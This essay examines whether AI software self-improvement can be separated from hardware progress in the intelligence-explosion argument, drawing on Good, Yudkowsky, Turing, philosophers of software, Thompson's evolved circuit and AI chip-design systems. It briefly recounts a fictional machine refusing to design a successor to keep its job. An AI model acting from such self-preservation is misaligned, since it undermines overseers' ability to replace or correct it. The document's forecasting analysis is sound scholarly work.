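# Can an AI's Improvement of Its Own Software Be Separated from Hardware Engineering in the Intelligence-Explosion Argument?

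## The intelligence-explosion argument and the place of self-modification in it

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. The idea dates from the early 1960s. It now matters in practice because AI companies use their existing AI systems to do much of the work of developing new ones.

A computing system's hardware is the physical machine, including its chips, memory, wiring and power supply. Its software is whatever someone can change by supplying information, without rebuilding the machine, though people draw the exact line in different places. Many current versions of the argument assume that AI could drive the acceleration through software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. This is called a software-only explosion or, in many papers, a "software intelligence explosion".

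The assumption that software can advance without better hardware matters a good deal for timing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. If software cannot advance without better hardware, any explosion would move at closer to the pace of hardware production.

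### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion its name and its standard form. The core of the argument takes up only a few lines of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
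2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and could design machines that are better still.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good did not write out step 4. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord supplies it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he reads the argument as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Step 3 also needs an added assumption to start the chain, because designing better machines than humans can is not quite the same as designing a machine better than oneself. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine at the limit of their ability, then that machine, as a better designer, should be able to go past that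 limit and so build something better than itself.

The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. A series of ever better machines need not be an explosion, because each machine might improve on the last by less than before, or take longer to do it. The conditions under which progress speeds up are a separate question. Ord therefore uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for all such processes, including those whose gains soon taper off. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) loosely defined "explosive" as far faster than anything yet seen in any science. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

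Good wrote of designing *machines*. A machine can be better than its predecessor because it has faster circuits, more circuits, or a better program. The five steps are the same in each case, and Good did not say in them which kind of improvement he meant.

Elsewhere in the 1965 paper, Good focused mostly on equipment. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the accuracy of a receiver's tuning representing the strength of a connection. Such a machine would learn by physically adjusting its parts. Good also mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself instead, "by acquiring new equipment". So he already considered self-modification,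 in which a system changes whatever produces its own behaviour, as well as the building of successors, though his example of self-modification happened to be new hardware.

The 1962 essay is more divided, and a couple of its pages contain much of the later dispute. There too the machine improves itself "by becoming larger". But Good also wrote that better computers and better programming techniques were both speeding up work on AI, "especially the latter", and he expected the work to grow exponentially because people could now modify programs in minutes rather than weeks. A little later in the essay, he wrote that programming techniques alone might never get a computer to take its instructions in ordinary typed language, and that builders might have to give the machine something of the brain's structure.

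### Seed AI

If step 2 refers to "programming AI" instead of "designing machines", Good's argument becomes an argument about software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made roughly this change in the late 1990s with the idea of a "seed AI". The term appears in his 1998 announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long document also titled *The Art of Seed AIs*. In a 1999 mailing-list message headed *Re: seed AI*, he said that he had invented the term, and he defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

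*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) gives the fullest early account, which is based on a contrast between two kinds of improvement. Human culture improves *weakly*. Knowledge accumulates and makes new knowledge easier to get, but the brains that do the work stay much the same. A seed AI would improve *strongly*, because its improvements would change the system that makes them. For example, an AI that sped up its routine for finding faults in code would then find faults sooner, including any that remained in that routine.

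Yudkowsky thought human programmers would have to do most of the work before a loop of this kind could begin, and he warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He placed the earliest seed AIs at the level of an optimizing compiler, a program that turns other programs into faster machine instructions. Such a compiler can improve code, but it has a fixed set of tricks and is finished once it has applied them. An AI's improvements would make it clever enough to see further improvements that had been out of its reach, but only much later.

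Yudkowsky's case that an AI could reach the later stages resembles Good's but sets a lower threshold, since the AI needs only to match its programmers, not surpass everybody. If people can write an AI of roughly human ability and go on improving it, he argued, it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that an AI of the same ability could never master the same programming problem. One objection is that a single AI of human ability amounts to one more programmer, which would hardly transform a large project. Chan and colleagues offer an answer that was not available in 2002. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. This answer makes the argument depend on hardware again, because the number of chips limits how many copies can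 run.

Yudkowsky's account also included hardware. He listed the ability to absorb new hardware as a separate advantage of artificial minds, and imagined a promising project winning the money to buy or rent hundreds of times more computing power. But he took intelligence to be "more software than hardware", and in his scheme the AI's rewriting of its own software already drives the process, while extra machines help it along. This emphasis persisted in Yampolskiy (2015), a survey of the field by a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, which has as its subject "recursively self-improving *software*".

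Some versions of the argument rely on a feedback loop through better hardware. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote equations for an intelligence explosion in which AI labour speeds up Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement of computer chips.

### What a present AI system consists of

The 1999 definition suits a program made of source code, which a skilled enough reader could follow and edit line by line. Most of what a present AI system can do comes from a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a very long series of simple arithmetical steps. The numbers that govern those steps are called weights. Nobody writes them by hand, and so far people understand only a little of what they do.

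The scaffold is ordinary code around the network that holds the prompts, gives the model tools such as a web browser, keeps its memory, and calls it repeatedly until a task is done. The training code produced the network's weights. All of this runs on chips.

Training sets the network's weights, which begin as more or less random numbers. The training code gives the network a piece of text or a task, scores the output, calculates which way to move each weight to improve the score, and shifts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Inference is the use of the finished network, for example to answer a question or write a program. During inference, the chips read the weights but normally don't change them.

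| Part | During training | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | May supply tasks and tools; its code usually stays the same | Its memory fills with notes and results; people or the AI can edit its code |
| Weights | Change at every step | Normally stay the same |
| Training code | Runs, usually unaltered; engineers revise it between runs | Does not run |
| Chips | Stay the same | Stay the same |

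"Rewriting its own source code" now covers several different acts. An AI that edits its scaffold can benefit within minutes, but its underlying model stays the same. An edit to the training code takes effect only when somebody, or the AI itself, starts another training run on a large number of chips. That run may produce a successor with new weights or change the weights of the existing model. Ord similarly distinguishes an AI that improves its own files from one that builds a new system, though he counts both as recursive self-improvement.

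It is an open question how much an AI can improve by the quick route. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write code, treats the scaffold as a list of explicit parts, such as the available tools and the order in which the system tries its methods. An AI can keep changing these parts while its weights stay frozen. The paper assumes that any given set of weights has a performance limit that no scaffold can exceed. On that assumption, unlimited self-improvement requires changes to the weights or to the network's design. Such a limit is plausible, but nobody knows how far above present performance it lies, and the paper warns against taking frozen weights as proof that a system's progress will level off.

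### The dispute and the four questions in it

One side holds that AI systems could keep finding better algorithms, code and training methods while the chips stay the same, with each gain speeding up the search for the next. The other holds that software and hardware improvement are one process, or at least depend on each other, so that neither can improve much without the other.

The first view has a compact mathematical form. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that the available chips can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates training compute, which creates AI systems, from inference compute, which runs them, and models the second. *Effective compute* is then

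X = ν × Z

where Z is the physical stock of compute, ν (the Greek letter nu) is the research output that AI gets from each unit of it on the tasks it can do, and X is the total supply of AI research labour. Doubling ν has the same effect on X as doubling the number of chips. A software-driven explosion, in Tadepalli's definition, is a self-sustaining acceleration in which Z and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

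The formula makes a substantive assumption by giving software and hardware separate symbols. An opponent would say that ν depends on Z, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, and does not show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would stop an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that point mixed. AI already contributes to both software and hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, generate artificial training data and design hardware.

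People who ask whether software improvement is "separable" from hardware improvement may be asking any of four things.

Whether every improvement can be classed as either software or hardware is a question of definition. Similarly, when a town paints a bus lane to speed up its buses, the paint physically changes the road but works only because drivers read it as a rule. The change could be classed as an improvement to the road or to the traffic regulations, depending on how those terms are defined.

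Or they may be asking about agency, that is, whether an AI can make one kind of improvement without outside help. A tenant can rearrange the furniture alone, but needs a builder, materials and the landlord's consent to move a wall. "Outside help" has to be defined carefully, because even a tenant who is only rearranging furniture depends on someone else for electricity.

It is also difficult to measure how much of an AI's improvement comes from software and how much from hardware. Suppose a runner trains with a new coach over the winter, buys new shoes in spring, and takes a minute off her best time. Her new time reflects the combined effect of both changes. She could run again in her old shoes to measure the effect of the coaching, but the result would be misleading if the coach had taught her a stride that suits the new pair.

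The last question is whether one kind of improvement can accelerate while the other stands still. For example, bakers with a single oven might find quicker ways to prepare dough and spend the time they save on finding more. Their output could accelerate for a while, or soon level off at the oven's capacity.

The answers can differ. An AI might speed up its own software on a fixed stock of chips while technicians replaced failed parts and a power company supplied the electricity. Its progress would then be separable in the sense of dynamics but, on a strict reading, not in the sense of agency. Researchers could also still measure most improvements if there were a few that nobody could classify. Tadepalli's model and Chan and colleagues' argument are both about dynamics. A critic who replies that a chip design is also just information is making a point about definition, and needs a further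 argument to connect it to the speed of progress.

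## Where the line between software and hardware lies

Under the working definition above, software is whatever someone can change by supplying information. The British mathematician Alan Turing made nearly the same distinction in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, about ten years before the word "software" came into use.

### Turing's two kinds of interference

Turing described two ways people can change a machine's behaviour from outside. In "screwdriver interference", they take parts out and put others in. In "paper interference", they give the machine information that alters what it does. Fitting a new gear to a loom is screwdriver interference, and feeding the loom a different set of punched cards is paper interference.

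Paper interference can do little with a loom, which can only weave, but it is very powerful for a kind of machine that Turing described in the 1930s. These computing machines read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape, and each follows its own fixed table of rules. Anyone can write out such a table in a standard form. A *universal* machine reads another machine's table from its tape and then does whatever that machine would have done. One universal machine can therefore stand in for all the others, and what Turing called "office work" replaces the engineering problem of building a new machine for every job.

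Electronic computers come close to this ideal because they store their instructions in the same kind of memory as the numbers they work on. Giving a computer a new job therefore only requires writing different instructions into its memory. Turing's example was the ACE, a computer then being planned, in which tables of instructions would fill much of the storage. A computer can also alter its own stored instructions, which makes a kind of self-modification possible.

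Universality concerns only which tasks a machine can do given unlimited time and storage. Turing thought memory did more than anything else to determine how complex a machine's behaviour could be. He put the memory of a computer then running in Manchester at 1,100 binary digits and that of the proposed ACE at 60,000. A better program might need less memory or fewer steps, but giving the Manchester machine more storage or faster circuits would have required physical changes to it.

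### Four accounts of the difference

On the most familiar account, software is abstract and hardware is physical. The same program can exist on a disk, on paper and in a computer's memory, and it survives the loss of any one copy, so it cannot be identical to any of them. *The software is in the holes* (Hey and Pápay, 2014) retells an anecdote about programmers working on an early aircraft computer, which makes the point that a box of punched cards has a weight but the software is in the holes.

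The account of software as abstract and hardware as physical has trouble explaining how software does things, since abstract objects don't. Steinhart, in *The Existence of Software*, objects that a computer virus is physical and that software objects have locations. Hardware also has an abstract side, since two chips can share a layout. One way to rescue the account is to find where the abstract and the physical meet. *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline*, published in *Minds and Machines*, puts the border roughly where a physical state, such as a voltage, comes to count as a 0 or a 1.

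The philosopher James Moor argued in 1978 that the distinction between software and hardware is useful in practice but does not separate two kinds of thing. Every program has some physical form, and engineers wired some early programs directly into the machine. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Moor thought the line depends on a person's work. A programmer may regard everything below the source code as hardware, while a circuit engineer may regard many of the machine's physical parts as software. Moor defined software, for a given person and computer, as the programs that person can change, and hardware as everything else.

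Under Moor's definition, a phone's operating system is software for the company that makes it and hardware for an owner who is locked out of it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to know what software is. William Duncan, whose account the encyclopedia also describes, draws a line that does not depend on who is allowed to edit the program. A program sets out what the machine should do. If the machine does something else, the machine has malfunctioned, whereas if the program fails to meet its designers' specification, the program has a bug. Moor's definition is better suited to the narrower question of what a particular person or AI can improve.

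Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, reaches a more radical conclusion, that software is simply pattern. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An array of symbols can reproduce any pattern as accurately as anyone likes.
2. Any array of symbols, even a random one, would be a meaningful program in some possible language on some possible machine.
3. Any pattern can take a physical form that a suitable machine could read.
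4. So any pattern could serve as software, including the arrangement of trees in the Yukon.

Physical machines have patterns too. Hardware is therefore also software, "but only because everything is".

One objection is that a word that applies to everything can't distinguish software from hardware. Suber denies that his result is trivial, but concedes that patterns differ enormously in how close they are to running. Some will run at once, some need translation first, and some need a machine that nobody can yet conceive of. He also distinguishes two ways in which software is soft. Its pattern can be transferred from one material to another, and it is easy to alter once it is there. Hardware usually has the first kind of softness, since the shape of a steel bracket can be copied in another material, but it rarely has the second. Suber's broad thesis doesn't help us estimate how fast an AI could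 improve itself, but how easily a pattern can be altered bears directly on that speed.

*Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* (Colburn, 1999) starts from a confused legal decision. The US State Department stopped an author from exporting a book on cryptography because it came with a floppy disk of encryption programs. The book could be exported without the disk, even though the same program text was printed in it, because officials treated the text as speech and the disk as part of a weapon.

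Colburn's solution is to separate the medium in which people describe a program from the medium in which it runs. A programmer writes a line such as c = a + b. One tool translates it into instructions for a particular type of processor, another turns those into ones and zeros, and a third sets the computer's memory elements to the corresponding physical states. Early programmers did this last step by hand, flipping switches. Colburn therefore calls software a "concrete abstraction" because it always has some physical form, but programmers can write it without thinking about the machine.

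The philosopher Nurbay Irmak, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, objects that this is a contradiction, because concrete things have a position in space and time and abstract things don't. A practical difficulty matters more here, which is that chip designers also write descriptions in text that tools convert in stages into something physical. Colburn's two media therefore describe how software works but don't distinguish it from chips.

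### Why equal function does not mean equal cost

Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Structured Computer Organization* sets out the engineering principle that hardware and software are logically equivalent. Designers can build any operation that a program performs into a circuit, and they can write a program that imitates any circuit's operation.

Multiplication can be done in either software or hardware. A processor with no multiplying circuit can work out 13 × 11 by adding and shifting. Since 11 is 8 + 2 + 1, the program adds 13 × 8, 13 × 2 and 13 × 1. It gets the first two by shifting, because moving a binary number's digits one place to the left doubles it. For two 32-digit binary numbers, this method takes up to 32 rounds of testing, adding and shifting, or roughly a hundred instructions. A dedicated circuit gives the same answer in a few ticks of the processor's clock.

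The two methods give the same results, but the circuit is faster and uses less energy per multiplication. However, it takes up space on the chip even when idle, and a mistake in it is permanent. The program is slow, but a programmer can correct a mistake in it the same day. Designers therefore tend to put an operation into hardware when it is common and unlikely to change, and to leave it in software when they expect to revise it.

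The equivalence between software and hardware is also limited, because a program that imitates a circuit must run on some physical machine and uses that machine's time and memory. A program can reproduce a faster computer's answers, but it takes longer to do so.

This kind of change differs from the changes that happen whenever a computer runs. The encyclopedia article *Hardware and Software* points out that hardware constantly changes its *state* but rarely its *form*. A light switch, for example, changes state each time someone flips it, but its parts stay the same. The article adds that most programs stay the same as they run and are easy to change between runs.

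### Six hard cases

The table applies these ideas to borderline cases. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip made of many small cells, with a memory that determines what each cell does and how the cells connect.

| Case | How someone changes it | Who can do so, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode: tiny instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out ordinary ones | Loads a patch as the computer starts | In practice only the manufacturer can write one; it loads in seconds |
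| Firmware: a program built into a device to run its basic functions | Overwrites a memory chip, or replaces the chip in older devices | The manufacturer usually writes it and the owner installs it in minutes |
| FPGA | Writes new settings into its memory | Anyone with access and design tools; microseconds to seconds |
| Fixed-function chip, such as a video decoder | Designs and manufactures another chip | Chip designers and a factory; months or years |
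| Model weights in memory | Loads a different file, or trains further | Whoever controls the computer; minutes to load, often months to train |
| Model weights fixed in silicon | Alters part of the chip's wiring and manufactures new chips | The chip company and a factory; about two months |

Three of the philosophers' accounts each treat all six items in the table alike. Suber counts them all as software. On the abstract-physical account and on Colburn's, each item has both a pattern that someone could write down and a physical thing that holds it. Only Moor's test separates the items, and its results depend on the person. For example, microcode is software for a few engineers at the manufacturer and hardware for almost everybody else.

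An item can also move from one row to another. In 1988, Suber described firmware as programs hardened into circuits that users could not easily alter. Many owners now update their firmware over the internet. There is also no sharp line between reconfiguring a chip and making one. According to TechInsights' *Flex Logix Drops Chips, Sticks With IP*, one company's reconfigurable circuits load a new workload in 3 microseconds. Some manufacturers keep a stock of half-finished chips, called gate arrays, and add only the final wiring to order. Tekmos, which sells them, says the cycle takes three to four weeks, compared with about four months for a chip made from scratch on a shared production run.

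The last row describes a real product. Taalas, a Toronto startup whose purchase the chipmaker AMD announced in August 2026, builds the weights of a finished AI model into the transistors of a chip. Its first chip, the HC1, holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* (2026) that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, and costs a twentieth as much to build. However, it cannot run any other model, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes, and its low-precision numbers make the model's answers somewhat worse.

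Even this chip has a part that software can change, a small ordinary memory beside the fixed weights. It holds the model's working notes and can also hold "adapters", small sets of extra weights that adjust the output of the fixed ones. An AI running on such chips could edit its scaffold and its adapters within minutes, but it would need new chips to replace its main weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that making these chips involves changing two of the metal layers, and that customers can go from a set of weights to working circuit boards in two months.

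The same 8 billion weights can therefore belong in either of the last two rows. They do nearly the same job in both, apart from the loss of precision, but replacing them takes minutes in one case and requires a factory in the other.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the examples so far, ease of change and ease of copying have gone together. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that was easy to change but hard to copy. As *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes, he used a computer program to search for an FPGA configuration by trial and error, without giving it any rules for how circuits should work.

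The circuit had to tell two tones apart by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's grid of cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The cells had no clock or outside components to time the signal with. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while one tone repeated every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible.

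A program on an ordinary PC started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the tones. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents selected with a preference for high scores, making many of them by splicing parents together and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each. None of the first 50 strings could do the task. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at five seconds per test.

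He then held cells at constant values and found that only 32 of the 100 affected the circuit's performance. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so they were probably affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in the chip's logical design. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C it had been exposed to during the search, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

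Thompson tested the final population by loading it into a different corner of the *same* chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, another in the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. This was a milder test than moving the circuit to a second chip of the same model, where he suspected it might fail. People sometimes cite the experiment as showing that the circuit failed on every other chip, but he reported no such result.

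Thompson's configuration was pure information that a PC could replace almost instantly, so it counts as software under both Turing's test and Moor's. But its 1,800 bits did not alone determine what the circuit would do, which also depended on the silicon and the temperature. In Suber's terms, the configuration was very easy to alter but hard to lift out intact.

The intelligence-explosion argument depends on software being easy to copy as well as easy to alter. If an AI finds a better algorithm, its company can run it on every suitable chip it owns. If improvements were like Thompson's circuit, each chip might need its own further search. Ordinary digital engineering largely prevents this by adding clocks and restricting how components can affect each other, so that the same bits give the same result on any working chip of the same type. Thompson thought these constraints wasted some of silicon's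 capabilities, and that his circuit used far less silicon than a human designer would have needed.

### A line of degree

Moor's account serves the explosion argument best, because that argument is about what an AI can change. But the account should cover not only whether the AI can change something, but also how quickly and cheaply it can do so and whose help it needs, since the argument depends on these too. Turing had already called "modifiable" a relative term, and Suber called softness a matter of degree.

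Suppose an AI needs three months to find its first improvement and half as long for each one after that. Ten improvements would take just under six months. If each improvement also required a two-month wait for new chips, the same ten would take about 26 months. Waiting would take up nearly all of the later rounds, and no round could be shorter than two months, however fast the AI became.

However, a fair comparison of software and hardware changes has to count the time and money spent finding a change as well as installing it. Loading new weights into memory takes minutes, but training them can take months. Taalas's head of products told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having it put into a reasonable volume of chips. By that estimate, fixing the weights in silicon adds only about 1% to the cost of a new model, though it also delays the model by two months.

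Defining "software" as whatever an AI can change quickly would also make the claim that AI could rapidly improve its software nearly circular. Under that definition, chips would count as software if an AI ran a very fast automated chip factory. Counting every change that leaves the installed chips in place as a software change avoids this problem. Tadepalli's model requires this definition because it holds the physical stock of compute constant. An FPGA's configuration and weights stored in memory are then software, while weights fixed in silicon are hardware. Differences in speed and cost among software changes still matter.

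Software and hardware are still hard to separate in FPGAs. A better configuration can get more useful calculations per second out of the same chip, so the compute it provides depends partly on the information used to configure it. The problem is much smaller for chips with fixed arithmetic circuits, such as the graphics processors that run most large AI models, because no program can increase the number of multiplications those circuits can perform each second.

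## Whether better chips count as better software

A chip with better circuits can do more multiplications per second, and an AI could design those circuits much as it writes a program. If the design counts as software, an AI that improves its chip designs is improving its software, and a "software-only" explosion would include much of what people usually call hardware progress.

### Designing a chip as writing code

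Chip designers write their processors rather than drawing them, as SiliconANGLE (2025) notes, usually in a language called Verilog. A line of Verilog can look like a line of an ordinary program, such as sum = a + b. But it describes a circuit that does the addition, whereas the line in the program tells an existing circuit to do it. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers specify what the chip should do, how fast, and on how much power.
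2. They describe its circuits in Verilog, at a level of detail known as RTL (register-transfer level), which sets out how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock.
3. They simulate the design running test programs, and prove some of its properties mathematically.
4. A tool translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
5. Other tools decide where the gates and larger blocks go, add the power and clock wiring, route the remaining wires, and check that signals arrive on time.
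6. The result is a layout file that gives the shapes on every layer of the chip. Engineers call sending it to the factory "tape-out".

All the work before tape-out is done on existing computers, and a tool that turns Verilog into gates works much like a compiler. Some engineers also write programs that generate circuits. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes Chisel, a tool for writing such programs that is built on a general-purpose programming language, and a team that used this approach in taping out eleven chips in five years.

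This is a good argument that designing a chip is the same kind of *work* as programming, and that an AI able to do one could learn to do the other. But it covers only part of hardware research, because improving the manufacturing process, for example to make smaller transistors, requires physical experiments.

### From layout file to data centre

A finished layout file doesn't make anything run faster until a factory has made the chip.

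Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design. Sequoia has invested in a company that hopes to shorten this, so it has some interest in making the current process sound slow. The times after tape-out in this table are rough.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers go from a specification to a layout file | 18 to 36 months |
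| First production run | The factory builds up the chip's layers on silicon wafers, then cuts and packages the chips | Several months |
| Testing | Engineers run the first chips; a serious fault means a new layout and another production run | Weeks, or many months if there is a fault |
| Volume production and installation | The factory makes the chips in quantity, and the buyer puts them into servers and data centres | Many months |

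Google's TPU v5e, one of the Tensor Processing Units it designs for its own AI work, gives an idea of the total time from design to use. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, date its tape-out to August 2020. In late August 2023, as Google was releasing the first details, The Next Platform reported that the chip was running in Google's data centres. The stages after tape-out therefore took at most three years, and possibly much less, since Google may have been using the chip long before describing it. If the design took 18 months, work on v5e began in early 2019, four and a half years before Google released those details.

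Faults in chip designs are common. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon and 75% ran behind schedule. The survey had a commercial sponsor and relied on self-reports, but even a much higher success rate would leave chip design riskier than most programming. Wang separates the time needed to write a candidate design, to establish that it is acceptable, and to make it. AI has mostly shortened the first. Wang also warns against treating the contrast with software as absolute, because software that controls something dangerous needs slow checking too. The contrast depends on how much time and money it takes to discover a failure and how easily one can go back.

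### AlphaEvolve's program edits and circuit edit

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has edited both programs and a circuit. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, automatic tests run and score each result, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports these gains:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain | When it took effect |
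|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average | In use for over a year by May 2025 |
| How a large matrix multiplication is divided up when Google trains its Gemini models | 23% faster on that operation, 1% off total training time | By May 2025 |
| The Verilog for a circuit that multiplies matrices | Removed unnecessary bits; no figure for speed or power | Due to go into an "upcoming" TPU in May 2025 |

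The 23% and the 1% are consistent if the operation took up about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. The 0.7% is equivalent to Google adding seven machines for every thousand it owned, without buying any.

All three edits were changes to a text, and the same system found them by the same method. AlphaEvolve could test a program by running it on the chips that would later use it, whereas the circuit had to pass checks on a description of a chip that did not yet exist. Google could then deploy the program edits on machines it already owned, but the circuit edit had to wait for a new generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, reports that a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve, presumably the same one, has gone into the silicon of "next-generation" TPUs. By then the data-centre rule had been saving computing time for at least two years.

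The 2026 update also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, calls this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". So AI already helps design the chips that AI runs on, although Google gives no figure for how much AlphaEvolve has improved them.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

AlphaChip, an older Google system, handles one step of chip layout, the placement of large ready-made blocks called macros, many of which are memories. Bad positions mean longer wires, which slow signals and use more power. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on a grid, gets a score based on wire length and crowding, and adjusts its neural network to score better in future. Google's researchers first train it on other designs so that it doesn't start from nothing on each new one.

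Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip could produce chip layouts at least as good as human ones on all the main measures in under six hours. They say Google taped out 10 of its layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium.

Other specialists doubt that Google's chip-placement method beats existing tools. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) alleges that the *Nature* paper left out critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. A group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng tried to reproduce them and found that older methods did better.

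Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had skipped preliminary training, which Goldie's team considers AlphaChip's main advantage. They also objected that the group had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested on chip designs meant for outdated manufacturing technology. They added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that *Nature* had investigated the complaints and upheld their paper.

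In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to meet these objections. They started from the trained weights that Google released in 2024, added designs for a 7-nanometre process, ran about ten times as many processes to collect training data as before, and trained for twice as long as recommended. They compared the results with those of simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones.

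Annealing got the best score in six of nine tests on the measure that AlphaChip trains to improve. A commercial tool produced the shortest final wiring in all but one test. AlphaChip beat annealing on one measure of signal timing in six of the nine, but it used far more computing time. On one large design it used about 21,500 processor-hours, by the group's conversion, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial tool.

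Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is private. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind internal trial in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 designs to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They say licence terms prevent them from publishing such comparisons. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public test designs but did not get them.

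Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that another tool would have done worse. The public tests are better evidence of how AlphaChip compares with other tools, though they don't include Google's TPU designs. I don't think AlphaChip has been proven to outperform the best conventional methods. Even if Google's account is right, AlphaChip sped up a step that was already short compared with the rest of the schedule. The human experts in Cheng and colleagues' tests needed less than 12 hours for each design.

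### AI-designed chips in 2026

Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to build a full loop in which AI designs better chips, which are then used to train better AI. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that the company wants to cut chip design from years to weeks and had raised $335 million by January 2026 with fewer than ten employees. *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (Semicon Leaders Asia, 2026) lists Nvidia's venture capital arm among the investors. So far, this is evidence about investors' expectations rather than about the chips themselves.

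Architect Labs, another startup, announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification written by two people. The AI also wrote the chip's low-level software. Redwood runs AI models today, but on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls it "a prototype and a projection".

In November another AI-designed processor, Frostbite, reached 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor core in tests before manufacture (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*). People chose the 25 test programs and let the AI agents tune the design on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). On the other 15, the advantage fell only to 3.83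 times, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from tailoring the design to the ten programs.

The larger companies are closer to mass production. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, says OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom taped out Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, in about nine months. It puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months and says AI is cutting this to less than a year. But Broadcom's engineers have long experience with such projects, so we can't tell from the nine-month figure how much of the time saved came from AI. OpenAI is also working with Synopsys on a model specialised in chip design. Synopsys plans to make Autopilot, a set of seven AI agents for chip development, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026).

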